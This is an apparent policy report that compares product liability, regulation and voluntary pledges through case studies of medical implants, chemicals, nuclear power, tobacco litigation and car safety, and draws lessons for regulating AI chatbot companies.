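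Shavell, who had proposed the framework for choosing between liability and regulation, later co-wrote a more skeptical article. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that for many widely sold products, the benefits of liability do not justify the cost. Manufacturers already lose sales when these products hurt customers, and they already have to meet safety regulations. The article cites studies of several such products to support the view that lawsuits add little to these pressures.

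According to Polinsky and Shavell, legal expenses average more than a dollar for each dollar that victims receive through the courts. Rubin and Shepherd cite similar figures, with costs and fees making up as much as 54% of all spending on the tort system, or $1.17 for each dollar that victims receive.

The law professors Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied in the same journal that a handful of studies could not support so broad a conclusion about safety. They also argued that product liability, besides deterring and compensating, lets injured people hold a manufacturer to account for wronging them, which a regulator's fine or an insurance payment does not.

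The second argument is about justice, and it could be right even if lawsuits prevented no injuries. The disagreement about safety is largely about who bears the burden of proof. Polinsky and Shavell ask for evidence that litigation has benefits, because it is expensive, while Goldberg and Zipursky treat it as an established right and ask for evidence that it is useless. The statistics are too weak to satisfy either demand, so whichever side has to prove its case tends to lose.

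Polinsky and Shavell's case against product liability gives AI companies less support than it gives carmakers. They thought liability could be worthwhile where market forces and regulation are weak, and both are weaker for AI than for cars. A parent choosing a chatbot can't easily tell how it will respond to a suicidal teenager, and people who might die in an AI-assisted attack may not be customers.

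### When suppliers leave the market

Liability can also make a company withdraw a product or refuse to supply it. The clearest case began in 1990, when Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its implants started to break up inside patients. The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of raw material for each implant and earned a few thousand dollars in total. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost over $40 million.

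DuPont stopped selling materials for all permanent implants, and other large suppliers did the same. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) measured the effect on new implants by comparing implant patents with patents for other medical devices. The comparison left out jaw and breast implants, where the safety problems had arisen.

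In a 2019 version of the study, Galasso and Luo estimated that implant patents fell by 36%. Foreign implant makers, which had better access to foreign suppliers, reduced their patenting less than American ones, so a general loss of interest in implants cannot explain the whole fall. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting began to recover gradually four to five years later.

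Galasso and Luo estimated the value of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the injuries that some of those devices would have caused. However, two earlier studies, one of them also by Galasso and Luo, found that higher liability was associated with more research or more patents on average, partly because it gives companies a reason to invent safer designs. A large supplier is most likely to withdraw from a risky use when it earns little from that use, the harm is hard to predict, and its small customers would go bankrupt if patients sued them. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where these conditions may arise.

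### The chemical industry's pledge

The best-known study of a voluntary program concerns Responsible Care, which the main American chemical trade association started in 1989. A few years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans who viewed the industry favorably fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s. Voluntary programs usually begin under such pressure. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, found them only in industries that the public distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

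Members of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce waste, for example, but did not specify by how much. Each company graded its own progress, and no outsider had to check the grades. The association had expelled no member for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic release reports that federal law required from factories, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

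Members improved slightly more slowly than nonmembers, by about a tenth of a standard deviation a year. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. However, few companies joined or left after the start, so there were few changes in membership for that second test to measure. The results suggest that the pledge did not speed up members' progress and may have slowed it.

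The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly 50% over the period, but most of the acceleration came from companies outside the program. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members. A simple before-and-after comparison would have missed this difference and made the program look like a success. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have shielded companies from criticism and shifted attention to non-members. They also found that companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. This and the members' smaller improvement both fit their worry that a pledge without penalties attracts companies that want the reputation without the work. However, members may have reported their releases more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier.

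In 2002 the association replaced voluntary peer review with a certification system. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, one reason was that the law had come to require most of the program, and only a quarter of it still went beyond regulations. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so their finding does not show whether certification worked better.

American nuclear operators seem to have done better with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they set up after the Three Mile Island accident. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged that the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice showed the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission then ordered a shutdown.

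It is hard to know how much the pledge contributed. The industry had few companies, regulation protected them from much of the usual competition, and the commission was inspecting them anyway. Every American operator belonged to the institute, so researchers could not compare members with nonmembers, as they could in the chemical industry.

### What carries over to AI

The hospital studies depended on injuries recorded in billing data, and the chemical studies depended on the toxic releases that factories must report every year. No comparable record exists of self-harm after conversations with chatbots, and there is no data on catastrophes that have never happened.

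AI products and companies also differ from those in these studies. Hospital care worsened gradually after the caps, and researchers needed years of data to detect the change. An AI company may replace its model several times in that period. King and Lenox studied about 1,500 companies, while only a handful build the most powerful AI models. If two of them change course after a lawsuit, that may be a large share of the industry but too few for a statistical test. Comparisons between states will also be difficult as long as companies offer the same chatbot nationwide, but they would become more useful if companies began to apply different safeguards in different states.

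The finding about the likelihood of punishment probably does apply to AI companies. Families may never find the conversations they would need to sue, so rules that preserve these records and give families access could deter companies more than higher damages would.

The implant case closely resembles the situation of companies that sell many small app makers access to a general-purpose model. If a therapy app harms its users and its maker has no money, the users may sue the model's developer instead. The developer could respond by refusing to serve any therapy app, including those that help people. But some withdrawals may protect users, as Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors may have done.

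The AI industry, like nuclear power, has a few leading companies whose reputations depend on one another. But it lacks nuclear power's protection from competition, and no American agency licenses AI models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. An AI safety pledge that lets each company grade itself is therefore more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care program in its early years.

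## What did lawsuits change in the tobacco industry?

American cigarette companies began making voluntary safety promises in 1954, settled state lawsuits in 1998 and came under a federal regulator in 2009. Because these came years apart, it is easier than in most industries to see what each one changed, although taxes and smoking bans also reduced smoking over the same period.

### Two broken promises

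In January 1954, after reports linked smoking to cancer in mice, cigarette companies and growers' groups published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. *TIRC Announced*, a page in an online archive of industry documents, reproduces the text. The sponsors wrote that they believed their products were "not injurious to health." They promised to cooperate with public health officials and to pay for research through a new committee, advised by scientists with no stake in the industry. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, ran the committee.

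Documents that emerged decades later show that Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research in 1953 and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. They also show that in 1962 his colleague Alan Rodgman wrote that the company had left much of its data on smoke unpublished, partly because it concerned cancer-causing compounds. The committee did fund research, but in a 1989 survey of its grantees, only one in six said their work had anything to do with smoking and health.

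The second promise came in 1964, the year the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, reported that smoking causes lung cancer. Nine manufacturers set up a Cigarette Advertising Code, agreeing not to aim advertising at young people or make false health claims. *Decision and Aftermath* (Pontius, 1966) traced the code's origins to the cancer scare of 1953. As written, the code was stronger than the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, because an administrator would screen every advertisement in advance. But *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States*, a review of the code's first 32 years by Richards, Tye and Fischer, found that the companies quietly dismantled the enforcement arm soon afterward. It also found that they regularly violated the code's main provisions while citing it as a reason not to regulate them.

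*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes an internal 1989 strategy paper, written for a large UK-based tobacco company, which shows that companies knew voluntary agreements did not work. They promoted these agreements anyway to prevent binding rules and gain access to governments.

### Why smokers lost and the states did not

Smokers and their families began suing in 1954 and won almost nothing for forty years. Jurors tended to think smokers had chosen the risk, and the warning labels that Congress required from 1966 strengthened that defense. The companies refused to settle and fought every procedural point until plaintiffs' lawyers ran out of money. In the best-known case, a New Jersey jury awarded Rose Cipollone's widower $400,000 in 1988, but an appeals court overturned it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that the labeling law pre-empted some of the family's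 claims but not those based on fraud. By then the case had cost the lawyers far more than the original award, and the family dropped it. Victims recovered compensation for almost none of the harm, so under the deterrence model the companies had little financial reason to change.

In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, newspapers reported on documents that a paralegal, Merrell Williams, had copied while working for lawyers of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. In one, from 1963, the company's general counsel had called nicotine addictive.

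Mississippi sued the tobacco companies that same month to recover what it had spent treating smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The companies usually argued that smokers had chosen to smoke, but they could not use that defense against a state. *A Complex Achievement*, a law journal article, describes this as shifting attention from smokers' responsibility to the companies' conduct. More than 40 states eventually sued.

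The states were far from certain to win. Viscusi and Hersch (2009), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, point out that the states, like smokers who sued, still had to prove wrongful conduct. Viscusi had also calculated that smoking saved governments money overall, because smokers die earlier and draw less in pensions and nursing care. Mississippi's lawyers called that argument "ghoulish" before any company had made it. No state's case reached a verdict, so the companies responded to the risk of losing.

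Liggett, the smallest of the major companies, was the first to settle, with five states in 1996 and with many more in 1997, when it also admitted that smoking causes cancer and handed over internal documents. The other companies then sought a national deal through Congress that would protect them from class actions and punitive damages. They abandoned it in 1998 after lawmakers removed those protections and raised the price. Meanwhile they settled separately with the four states whose cases were most advanced (Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota) for a total of $36.8 billion.

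### The 1998 agreement

In November 1998 the four largest tobacco companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the attorneys general of 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying as long as they sell cigarettes in the United States. More than 45 companies have joined the agreement, according to *The Master Settlement Agreement*, by the National Association of Attorneys General.

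The agreement also disbanded three industry bodies, the Tobacco Institute, the Center for Indoor Air Research and the Council for Tobacco Research (the renamed research committee of 1954). It bars companies from misrepresenting the health effects of tobacco, agreeing with one another to suppress research, and lobbying against certain state laws meant to reduce youth smoking. Courts in each state entered the main terms as consent judgments. The full text in R.J. Reynolds' *Master Settlement Agreement* (2024) shows that some terms have no end date, while others expired within a few years.

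| Term | What the companies accepted | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | No targeting of youth, cartoons, billboards, branded clothing or paid placement in films | Permanently |
| Yearly payments | $4.5 billion in 2000, rising to $9 billion from 2018, before adjustments | Permanently |
| Documents | Publication online of documents handed over in lawsuits | Until June 2010 |
| Inspection | States may examine records and interview staff if they suspect a breach | Seven years |
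| Public education | $1.45 billion for a national campaign, before adjustments | 1999 to 2003 |
| Pack size | No packs of fewer than 20 cigarettes | Until the end of 2001 |

Some of these changes began before the agreement. R.J. Reynolds retired Joe Camel, its cartoon mascot, in 1997, while the Federal Trade Commission was pursuing a case over the character's appeal to children. The agreement then banned cartoons for every company that signed, so R.J. Reynolds could not bring the character back.

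The documents stayed public after the requirement to publish them ended. A public archive now holds 14 million of them, according to American Museum of Tort Law's *'98 Tobacco Settlement*. Viscusi and Hersch note that publication lowered the cost of later lawsuits because new plaintiffs no longer had to pay for the same discovery. The companies could still face such lawsuits because the agreement settled only government claims, as Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019) explains. Thousands of Florida smokers later sued individually, and many won.

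### Who paid

The companies' payments rise and fall with the number of cigarettes they sell, so the settlement works like a tax on each pack. A fixed penalty would have fallen on shareholders, because it would not have changed the most profitable price. Under the settlement, each company could raise its price because its main rivals faced the same cost and addicted smokers keep buying when the price goes up.

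Sloan, Mathews and Trogdon (2004), in *Impacts of the Master Settlement Agreement on the tobacco industry*, compared the companies' settlement costs with the increase in cigarette prices. The companies owed about $0.40 a pack in 1999, including the four separate settlements, but raised the price by $0.73, or nearly 30%. More generous coupons and promotions offset only $0.09 of the increase. The settlement reduced smoking mainly by making cigarettes more expensive. An investor who put $100 into tobacco shares at the start of 1999 had $162 by the end of 2002, while $100 in the S&P 500 index of large companies fell to $73. The settlement does not seem to have been a severe punishment, although tobacco shares might have done even better without the litigation.

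### Why youth smoking fell

The share of high school students who smoke fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 6.0% in 2019. The National Association of Attorneys General attributes much of this to the settlement, but *Dramatic Reductions in Cigarette Smoking Prevalence among High School Youth* notes that it coincided with other policies. Researchers have therefore tried to separate the causes.

Of the changes the lawsuits caused, higher cigarette prices have the best-supported effect on smoking. *The impact of the Master Settlement Agreement on cigarette consumption* (Sloan and Trogdon, 2004) estimated that by 2002 the settlements had cut smoking by 13% among people aged 18 to 20 and by 5% among those aged 21 to 64, mostly through higher prices. This is roughly what standard assumptions predict. *US Nicotine Vaping Product SimSmoke Simulation Model* assumes that a 10% price increase reduces smoking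 by 6% at ages 14 to 17, 4% at ages 18 to 24 and 1% at ages 35 to 64. The 1999 price increase was about 26% after promotional discounts, which implies a fall in smoking of about 16% at ages 14 to 17 and 10% at ages 18 to 24.

But such predictions can be wrong. In *The Effect of the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement on Prenatal Smoking*, Levy and Meara examined records of 10 million births. Earlier research implied that the price jump would cut smoking during pregnancy by 7% to 21%, but they found a much smaller fall.

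State legislatures also raised prices by increasing cigarette taxes. The average state tax rose by nearly 90% over the period covered by *Cigarette Taxes and the Master Settlement Agreement* (Trogdon and Sloan, 2006). Adjusted for inflation, the price of a pack rose from $3.60 in 2002 to $6.60 in 2019. The settlement can explain little of that increase because its main effect on prices came soon after it was signed.

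Part of the settlement money paid for "truth", a national television campaign that showed teenagers how cigarette companies had marketed to them and hidden the dangers of smoking. *Evidence of a Dose-Response Relationship Between truth Antismoking Ads and Youth* (Farrelly et al., 2005) compared smoking trends with the amount of advertising students were exposed to, using surveys of about 50,000 students a year. Smoking fell from 25.3% of students in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002, and the paper attributed 22% of that fall, or about 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign. The estimate may be too high, since the campaign reached cities more than rural areas and city teenagers already smoked less.

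Researchers ran an experiment that increased advertising for "truth" in some randomly chosen communities and not in others. The result was inconclusive, because awareness of the campaign differed so little between the two groups that smoking did not differ measurably either. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) instead compared individual students from the same study. Those who remembered seeing "truth" often were less likely to start smoking. Students who remembered the tobacco industry's own "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign were more likely to say they would smoke soon. What students remember is weak evidence of a campaign's effect, because teenagers who dislike smoking may pay more attention to advertisements against it. One of the researchers also worked for the foundation that ran "truth". Any benefit may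 also fade. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* found no sign that exposure in the last year of high school prevented people from starting to smoke by age 19 or 20.

The effect of the marketing bans is the hardest to isolate, because the bans applied nationwide at the same time as the price increase. Spending on billboards and transit advertising collapsed, so the companies obeyed the bans. Sloan and Trogdon found some evidence that policies other than price affected younger smokers, but nobody has shown that the bans alone caused a large part of the decline.

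### Where the money and the marketing went

The agreement let states spend the payments as they liked. Between 2000 and 2005 the states received $52.6 billion, including $16 billion raised by selling future payments to investors. Viscusi and Hersch report that only 3.5% of the funds went to tobacco control. Tennessee used its entire allocation to balance its budget, and Kentucky spent half of its share to help tobacco farmers.

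Even successful programs lost their funding. States cut prevention budgets by 28% after 2002, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New CDC Study Finds Kids Are Seeing Fewer State Anti-Smoking TV Ads*. Florida ended a youth campaign, also called "truth", that it had funded with money from its own settlement. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) found that smoking was still falling in 2004 but had risen significantly by 2006 among those aged 16 and over.

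The payments also gave states a financial interest in the companies' survival. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.2 billion over its "light" cigarettes and to post a $12 billion bond if it wanted to appeal. The company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states, and the states' tobacco bonds lost a fifth of their value. Dozens of attorneys general, who had sued the company a few years earlier, asked the court to reduce the appeal bond. The Illinois Supreme Court later overturned the verdict.

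The companies moved their marketing into channels that the agreement left open. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement (MSA)*, the agreement places no specific limits on advertising in magazines or inside stores, and it allows human characters such as the Marlboro cowboy. But most of the new money went into discounts. Payments to retailers and other price cuts grew from $3.4 billion in 1998 to $10.6 billion in 2005, adjusted for inflation. Together with coupons and free packs, they made up 93% of marketing spending in 2005. Viscusi and Hersch argue that these are price reductions rather than advertising, so they do not show that the advertising bans failed. But the discounts did undo part of the price increase that was keeping people from smoking. Keeler, Hu and colleagues (2004), in *The US National Tobacco Settlement*, estimated that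 higher prices reduced cigarette consumption per person by 8.3%, and that increased advertising offset between a third and a little over half of that reduction.

### The racketeering judgment and the 2009 law

The federal government brought its own case in 1999 under a racketeering law. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that the companies had conspired for half a century to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking, and that they were likely to continue despite the 1998 agreement. But an appeals court had already decided that this law allows judges to prevent future violations, not to take past profits. The government therefore could not obtain the $280 billion it had sought, and Kessler concluded she could not order the companies to pay for a program to help smokers quit.

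In 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ordered the tobacco companies to stop calling cigarettes "light" or "low tar" and to publish corrective statements about what they had hidden. The companies appealed the judgment until 2010 and then disputed the wording of the statements, which first appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017. Signs in stores followed in 2023, 17 years after the ruling. Even an enforceable court order may do little to inform the public when the defendant can afford to keep contesting its wording.

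In August 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule that would have restricted the sale and marketing of cigarettes to minors, according to a FindLaw article from the time. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in 2000 because Congress had never given the agency power over tobacco. Congress granted that power in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which Viscusi and Hersch trace to the failed national settlement of 1997 and 1998.

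Under the act, companies must disclose their ingredients to the FDA and obtain its permission before selling a new product. The agency can set standards for what cigarettes contain, including a limit on nicotine, but it cannot reduce nicotine to zero or ban all cigarettes. The act itself prohibited most flavored cigarettes, except menthol, and the unapproved use of words such as "light". The ban on those words took effect in June 2010, the same month that the companies' last appeal against Kessler's judgment failed. The FDA did not formally propose a limit on nicotine until January 2025.

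The settlement could restrict marketing in ways that a statute might not. In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts' rules against outdoor tobacco advertising near schools and playgrounds, partly on free-speech grounds. By then the companies had removed their billboards nationwide, because they had agreed to do so in the settlement and had given up the right to object. The National Association of Attorneys General still considers that waiver an advantage over the FDA's powers. Lawsuits also forced the companies to disclose their files, which no regulator had managed to do.

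But the settlement bound only the companies that signed it. Those that didn't could have sold cheaper cigarettes, so the settlement gave states a financial reason to pass laws requiring them to pay a similar amount into a reserve fund. The settlement also didn't regulate the cigarette itself, and Congress had to grant the power to control ingredients, nicotine and new products.

### Is AI having a "Big Tobacco moment"?

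Journalists and lawyers have often called the lawsuits against social media companies a "Big Tobacco moment", and some now apply the phrase to AI. Meta's 2026 settlement with the states makes the comparison more tempting. The legal strategy is similar, since attorneys general are again suing over harm to young people and using internal documents to challenge companies' public statements.

No redesign has made a cigarette safe. Companies added filters and lowered the tar that machines measured, but smokers made up for it by puffing harder or smoking more. Selling fewer cigarettes was the only reliable way to reduce the harm, so a settlement that raised the price helped even though states wasted most of the money. An AI company, by contrast, can change how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager without withdrawing the chatbot. A similar charge per user would do much less good, because many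 people use chatbots for free and the aim is to make chatbots safer rather than to reduce their use. Terms that require changes in conduct therefore matter more in an AI settlement than the size of the payment.

Those terms are also harder to enforce. Anyone can see whether a billboard has been taken down, but a company can weaken a chatbot's safeguards overnight without outsiders noticing. Inspection rights that expire after seven years were tolerable for cigarettes, which hardly change, but would leave a serious gap in oversight of software.

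The 1998 agreement did not cover e-cigarettes, because it defines a cigarette as something that contains tobacco and e-cigarettes heat a nicotine liquid. By 2019, cigarette smoking among high school students had fallen to 6.0%, but more than a quarter of these students were vaping. The FDA extended its rules to e-cigarettes in 2016 without a new law, because the 2009 act allowed it to cover other tobacco products. The attorneys general, however, had to file new lawsuits, and Juul, the leading brand among teenagers, did not reach its largest settlements with them until 2022 and 2023, after youth vaping had peaked.

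## What made cars safer: lawsuits, rules or industry pledges?

American carmakers have dealt with lawsuits, rules and industry pledges, sometimes over the same part of a car. Injured people have sued them since the 1910s, Congress began regulating car design in 1966, and 20 carmakers made a joint safety pledge in 2016. The evidence on car safety is also better than for most products, because police report crashes and the government counts deaths.

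### Standards and recalls

In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a book on dangerous car design whose first chapter drew on lawsuits by people hurt in the Chevrolet Corvair. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act the next year. The lawsuits therefore contributed to the law, but General Motors probably contributed as much by hiring private detectives to look into Nader's life, for which its president had to apologize to a Senate committee.

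The act requires the Secretary of Transportation to issue standards that are practicable, meet a safety need and are stated in objective terms, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). Carmakers do not need government approval before selling a model. They certify that it meets the standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency in charge, buys and tests some cars.

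If a car fails a standard or has some other safety defect, the company must tell the owners, and since 1974 it has also had to repair the car for free. Most recalls start with a report from the company, but NHTSA can also investigate and order one. Recalls also cover dangers that no standard mentions, so the law can deal with faults that nobody foresaw. The act still allows lawsuits, and a company can be liable to someone its car injured even if it met every standard.

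Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), of NHTSA's statistics center, examined the costs and benefits of the standards from 1968 to 2019. According to Collision Repair Mag, the agency credits the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths and 49 million injuries. It estimates the benefits at $17.3 trillion and the costs at about $1 trillion.

Such totals come from comparing real cars with hypothetical ones that lack the safety technology, and carmakers would have installed some of it without a rule. The agency estimates that safety technology saved 115 lives in 1960, before any federal standard existed. FairWarning's *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths* reports a much higher total from the epidemiologist Leon Robertson, 5.8 million deaths prevented between 1968 and 2015, but he also counted the effects of seat belt and drunk-driving enforcement. The estimates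 differ mostly over how many people would have died otherwise, which nobody can observe. Even if half the lives in the agency's lower total were saved by technology that carmakers would have adopted anyway, the standards saved hundreds of thousands.

### Airbags and the insurers' lawsuit

The first federal standard on protecting people in a crash, issued in 1967, required only seat belts, and too few people wore them. In 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed requiring "passive" protection, which works without any action by the passenger. The two candidates were the airbag and an automatic belt attached to the door. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the department issued about 60 rulemaking notices as it imposed, amended, rescinded, reimposed and again rescinded the requirement.

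Public resistance caused the first retreat. For cars built from August 1973, companies could install either passive protection or an interlock that stopped the car from starting until people buckled up. Most chose the interlock, which drivers hated, and in 1974 Congress prohibited any standard that relied on it. Two years later Transportation Secretary William Coleman found passive protection feasible but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist that too. His successor, Brock Adams, restored it in 1977. NHTSA estimated at the time that passive protection could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

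The Reagan administration rescinded the rule in 1981. Carmakers planned to comply by putting automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and owners could easily and permanently detach most of these belts. NHTSA concluded that the industry might spend $1 billion for very little safety benefit. State Farm and other car insurers, which paid for many crash injuries, challenged the decision in court.

In June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that NHTSA had not justified the rescission. The agency's objection to detachable belts did not apply to airbags, and it had never considered requiring airbags alone. The Court also held that removing a safety standard must meet the same legal test as creating one. This makes regulation more durable than a promise, which a company can drop without giving reasons. But the airbag rule was still exposed to politics, because the Court only sent the question back to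 the department.

In 1984, the department responded by requiring automatic belts or airbags in all cars after 1989, unless states covering two-thirds of the population passed seat belt laws, according to a case outline by LSU Law. Carmakers campaigned for such laws, which got more people to wear belts, but too few states passed laws that met the department's conditions. The 1984 standard followed nearly 15 years of analysis, rulemaking and litigation, according to a U.S. Department of Justice brief.

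Consumer demand then led carmakers to install more airbags than the rule required. Chrysler's chief executive, Lee Iacocca, had long opposed airbags, but by 1990 the company was installing them for the driver in all its American-built cars and advertising them heavily, and other companies followed. In 1991 Congress required airbags for both front seats in all new cars by the 1998 model year. NHTSA estimates that airbags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017.

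Early airbags also killed nearly 300 people in low-speed crashes, many of them children. One reason was that the federal test used an unbelted dummy the size of an adult man, so the bags had to inflate with great force. NHTSA relaxed the test in 1997. A flawed standard can endanger more people than one company's bad design because it can put the same fault in every car.

Injury lawsuits had less influence on airbags than the insurers' case against the government. People hurt in cars without airbags argued that leaving them out was a design defect. In 2000 the Supreme Court blocked these claims by five votes to four in *Geier v. American Honda*, because regulators had deliberately written the 1984 rule to let carmakers choose among several kinds of protection. A federal rule that permits a weaker safeguard can therefore pre-empt lawsuits over the lack of a stronger one.

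### The Ford Pinto

In May 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw suffered severe burns. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), Ford let styling determine where the fuel tank went. The tank sat behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a collision, and was close to bolts that could puncture it.

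In Ford's own tests, the fuel tank of a production Pinto had torn open in a barrier crash at 21 miles per hour. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe when a car the size of the one that hit Gray's struck the Pinto at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run crash testing, testified that top management knew about the problem and went ahead to save money.

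Ford was under pressure to recall the Pinto before the verdict that is often given credit for the recall. In August 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* published an exposé of the car that drew partly on documents from lawsuits, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages in February 1978, on top of $2.5 million in compensation. NHTSA made an initial finding of a defect in May, and in June Ford agreed to recall about 1.5 million cars. The verdict may have sped up Ford's decision, but the company also faced an order from the regulator.

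The final award alone was too small to make the safeguard worth its cost to Ford. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, so Ford owed Grimshaw and Gray's family about $6.6 million. Adding $15.30 of parts to each recalled car would have cost about $23 million. The jury's original award would have exceeded that cost, and so would the reduced award combined with a few more like it.

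The best-known document in the Pinto affair is a 1973 Ford memo that compared the cost of preventing fuel leaks with the value of the lives saved. Ford wrote it for NHTSA about a proposed standard on leaks in rollovers, and it covered cars and light trucks across the whole American industry. Ford estimated the cost at $137 million, or $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, and the benefit at about $49.5 million, using NHTSA's figure of $200,000 for each death. Grimshaw's jury never saw the memo. Many accounts wrongly treat it as the calculation that led Ford to leave the Pinto's tank unprotected, as the law professor Gary Schwartz showed in 1991.

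Correcting this story does not clear Ford, because the California Court of Appeal relied on different evidence, including an internal report on how much Ford could save by postponing even minimal fixes to its fuel systems. Ford wrote that report with a proposed federal standard in mind. When a rear-impact standard finally took effect for 1977 models, Ford had to change the design of new Pintos, a year before it recalled the older ones.

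### GM's ignition switch

In some GM cars of the 2000s, such as the Chevrolet Cobalt, a jolt or a heavy key ring could turn the ignition switch out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. NHTSA staff noticed that airbags were failing in these cars, but the agency decided against a formal investigation in 2007 and again in 2010. It did not realize that the airbags depended on the position of the switch, and GM did not explain this.

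Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in a Cobalt in 2010, and her parents sued GM. An engineer working for the family compared her car's switch with a newer replacement and found that they differed inside despite having the same part number. GM had quietly strengthened the switch in 2006 without fixing the cars already on the road. In April 2013 the family's lawyer confronted the GM engineer responsible for the switch with this evidence during sworn questioning.

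GM settled the case confidentially that September and began recalling cars in February 2014. The first recall left out some models with the same switch. The family's lawyer wrote to NHTSA to object, and GM added more cars within a week. It eventually recalled about 2.6 million. A compensation fund run by an outside lawyer accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, and GM paid $900 million to resolve a federal criminal case.

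This is unusually strong evidence that a private lawsuit caused a safety change. The regulator had passed up two chances to investigate, no press campaign was under way, and GM's inquiry traced the discovery to the Meltons' case. The case was an ordinary suit over a single death, and it mainly contributed information that GM had not given the agency. But the suit could not have gotten anyone else's car repaired, because the settlement only bound GM to pay one family. The recall law required GM to notify every owner and replace the part.

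Fear of liability had also failed for years to produce this result. GM's lawyers were settling claims over Cobalt crashes before 2013, so the company was already paying for some of the harm. But managers treated each crash as a separate case, and nobody with the authority to order a recall connected the crashes. The simple deterrence model depends on a company understanding the claims against it.

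### Graham's case studies

In 1991 John Graham, a risk analyst then at Harvard, published case studies of product liability and car design. He found little evidence that lawsuits had been necessary for the safety improvements he studied. Consumer demand, regulation and engineers' sense of professional responsibility would have been enough, although liability seemed to have brought some of the improvements sooner. Polinsky and Shavell later cited this work in their argument against product liability.

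The Pinto fits Graham's conclusion fairly well, since a federal standard changed the new cars and lawsuits mostly added to the pressure to recall the old ones. Speeding up a safety change can still matter a great deal when people are driving the dangerous model every day. Graham's method also depends on judging what would have happened without the lawsuits, and the causes are hard to separate when lawsuits supply the documents that journalists and regulators use.

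The ignition switch defect, which came to light two decades later, is a stronger case for liability than any Graham could have considered in 1991. Buyers could not see the defect, and the regulator had looked for it without success, so neither consumer demand nor regulation was likely to get it fixed, at least until another crash gave investigators a better clue.

### The automatic braking pledge

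An automatic emergency braking system detects an imminent collision and brakes if the driver does not. In March 2016 NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization that car insurers fund, announced that 20 carmakers had agreed to make these systems standard on nearly all new light vehicles by September 2022. The 20 carmakers made more than 99% of the light vehicles sold in the United States, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

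Unlike the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, this pledge had a numerical target and a deadline. Each company promised to equip at least 95% of its vehicles with automatic emergency braking and reported its share every year, and IIHS published the results. Mercedes-Benz and Tesla were the first to reach 95%, followed by Audi and Volvo (IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target*). Stellantis, which makes Jeep and Ram vehicles, was at only 43% in 2021 but passed the target a year later (IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022)).

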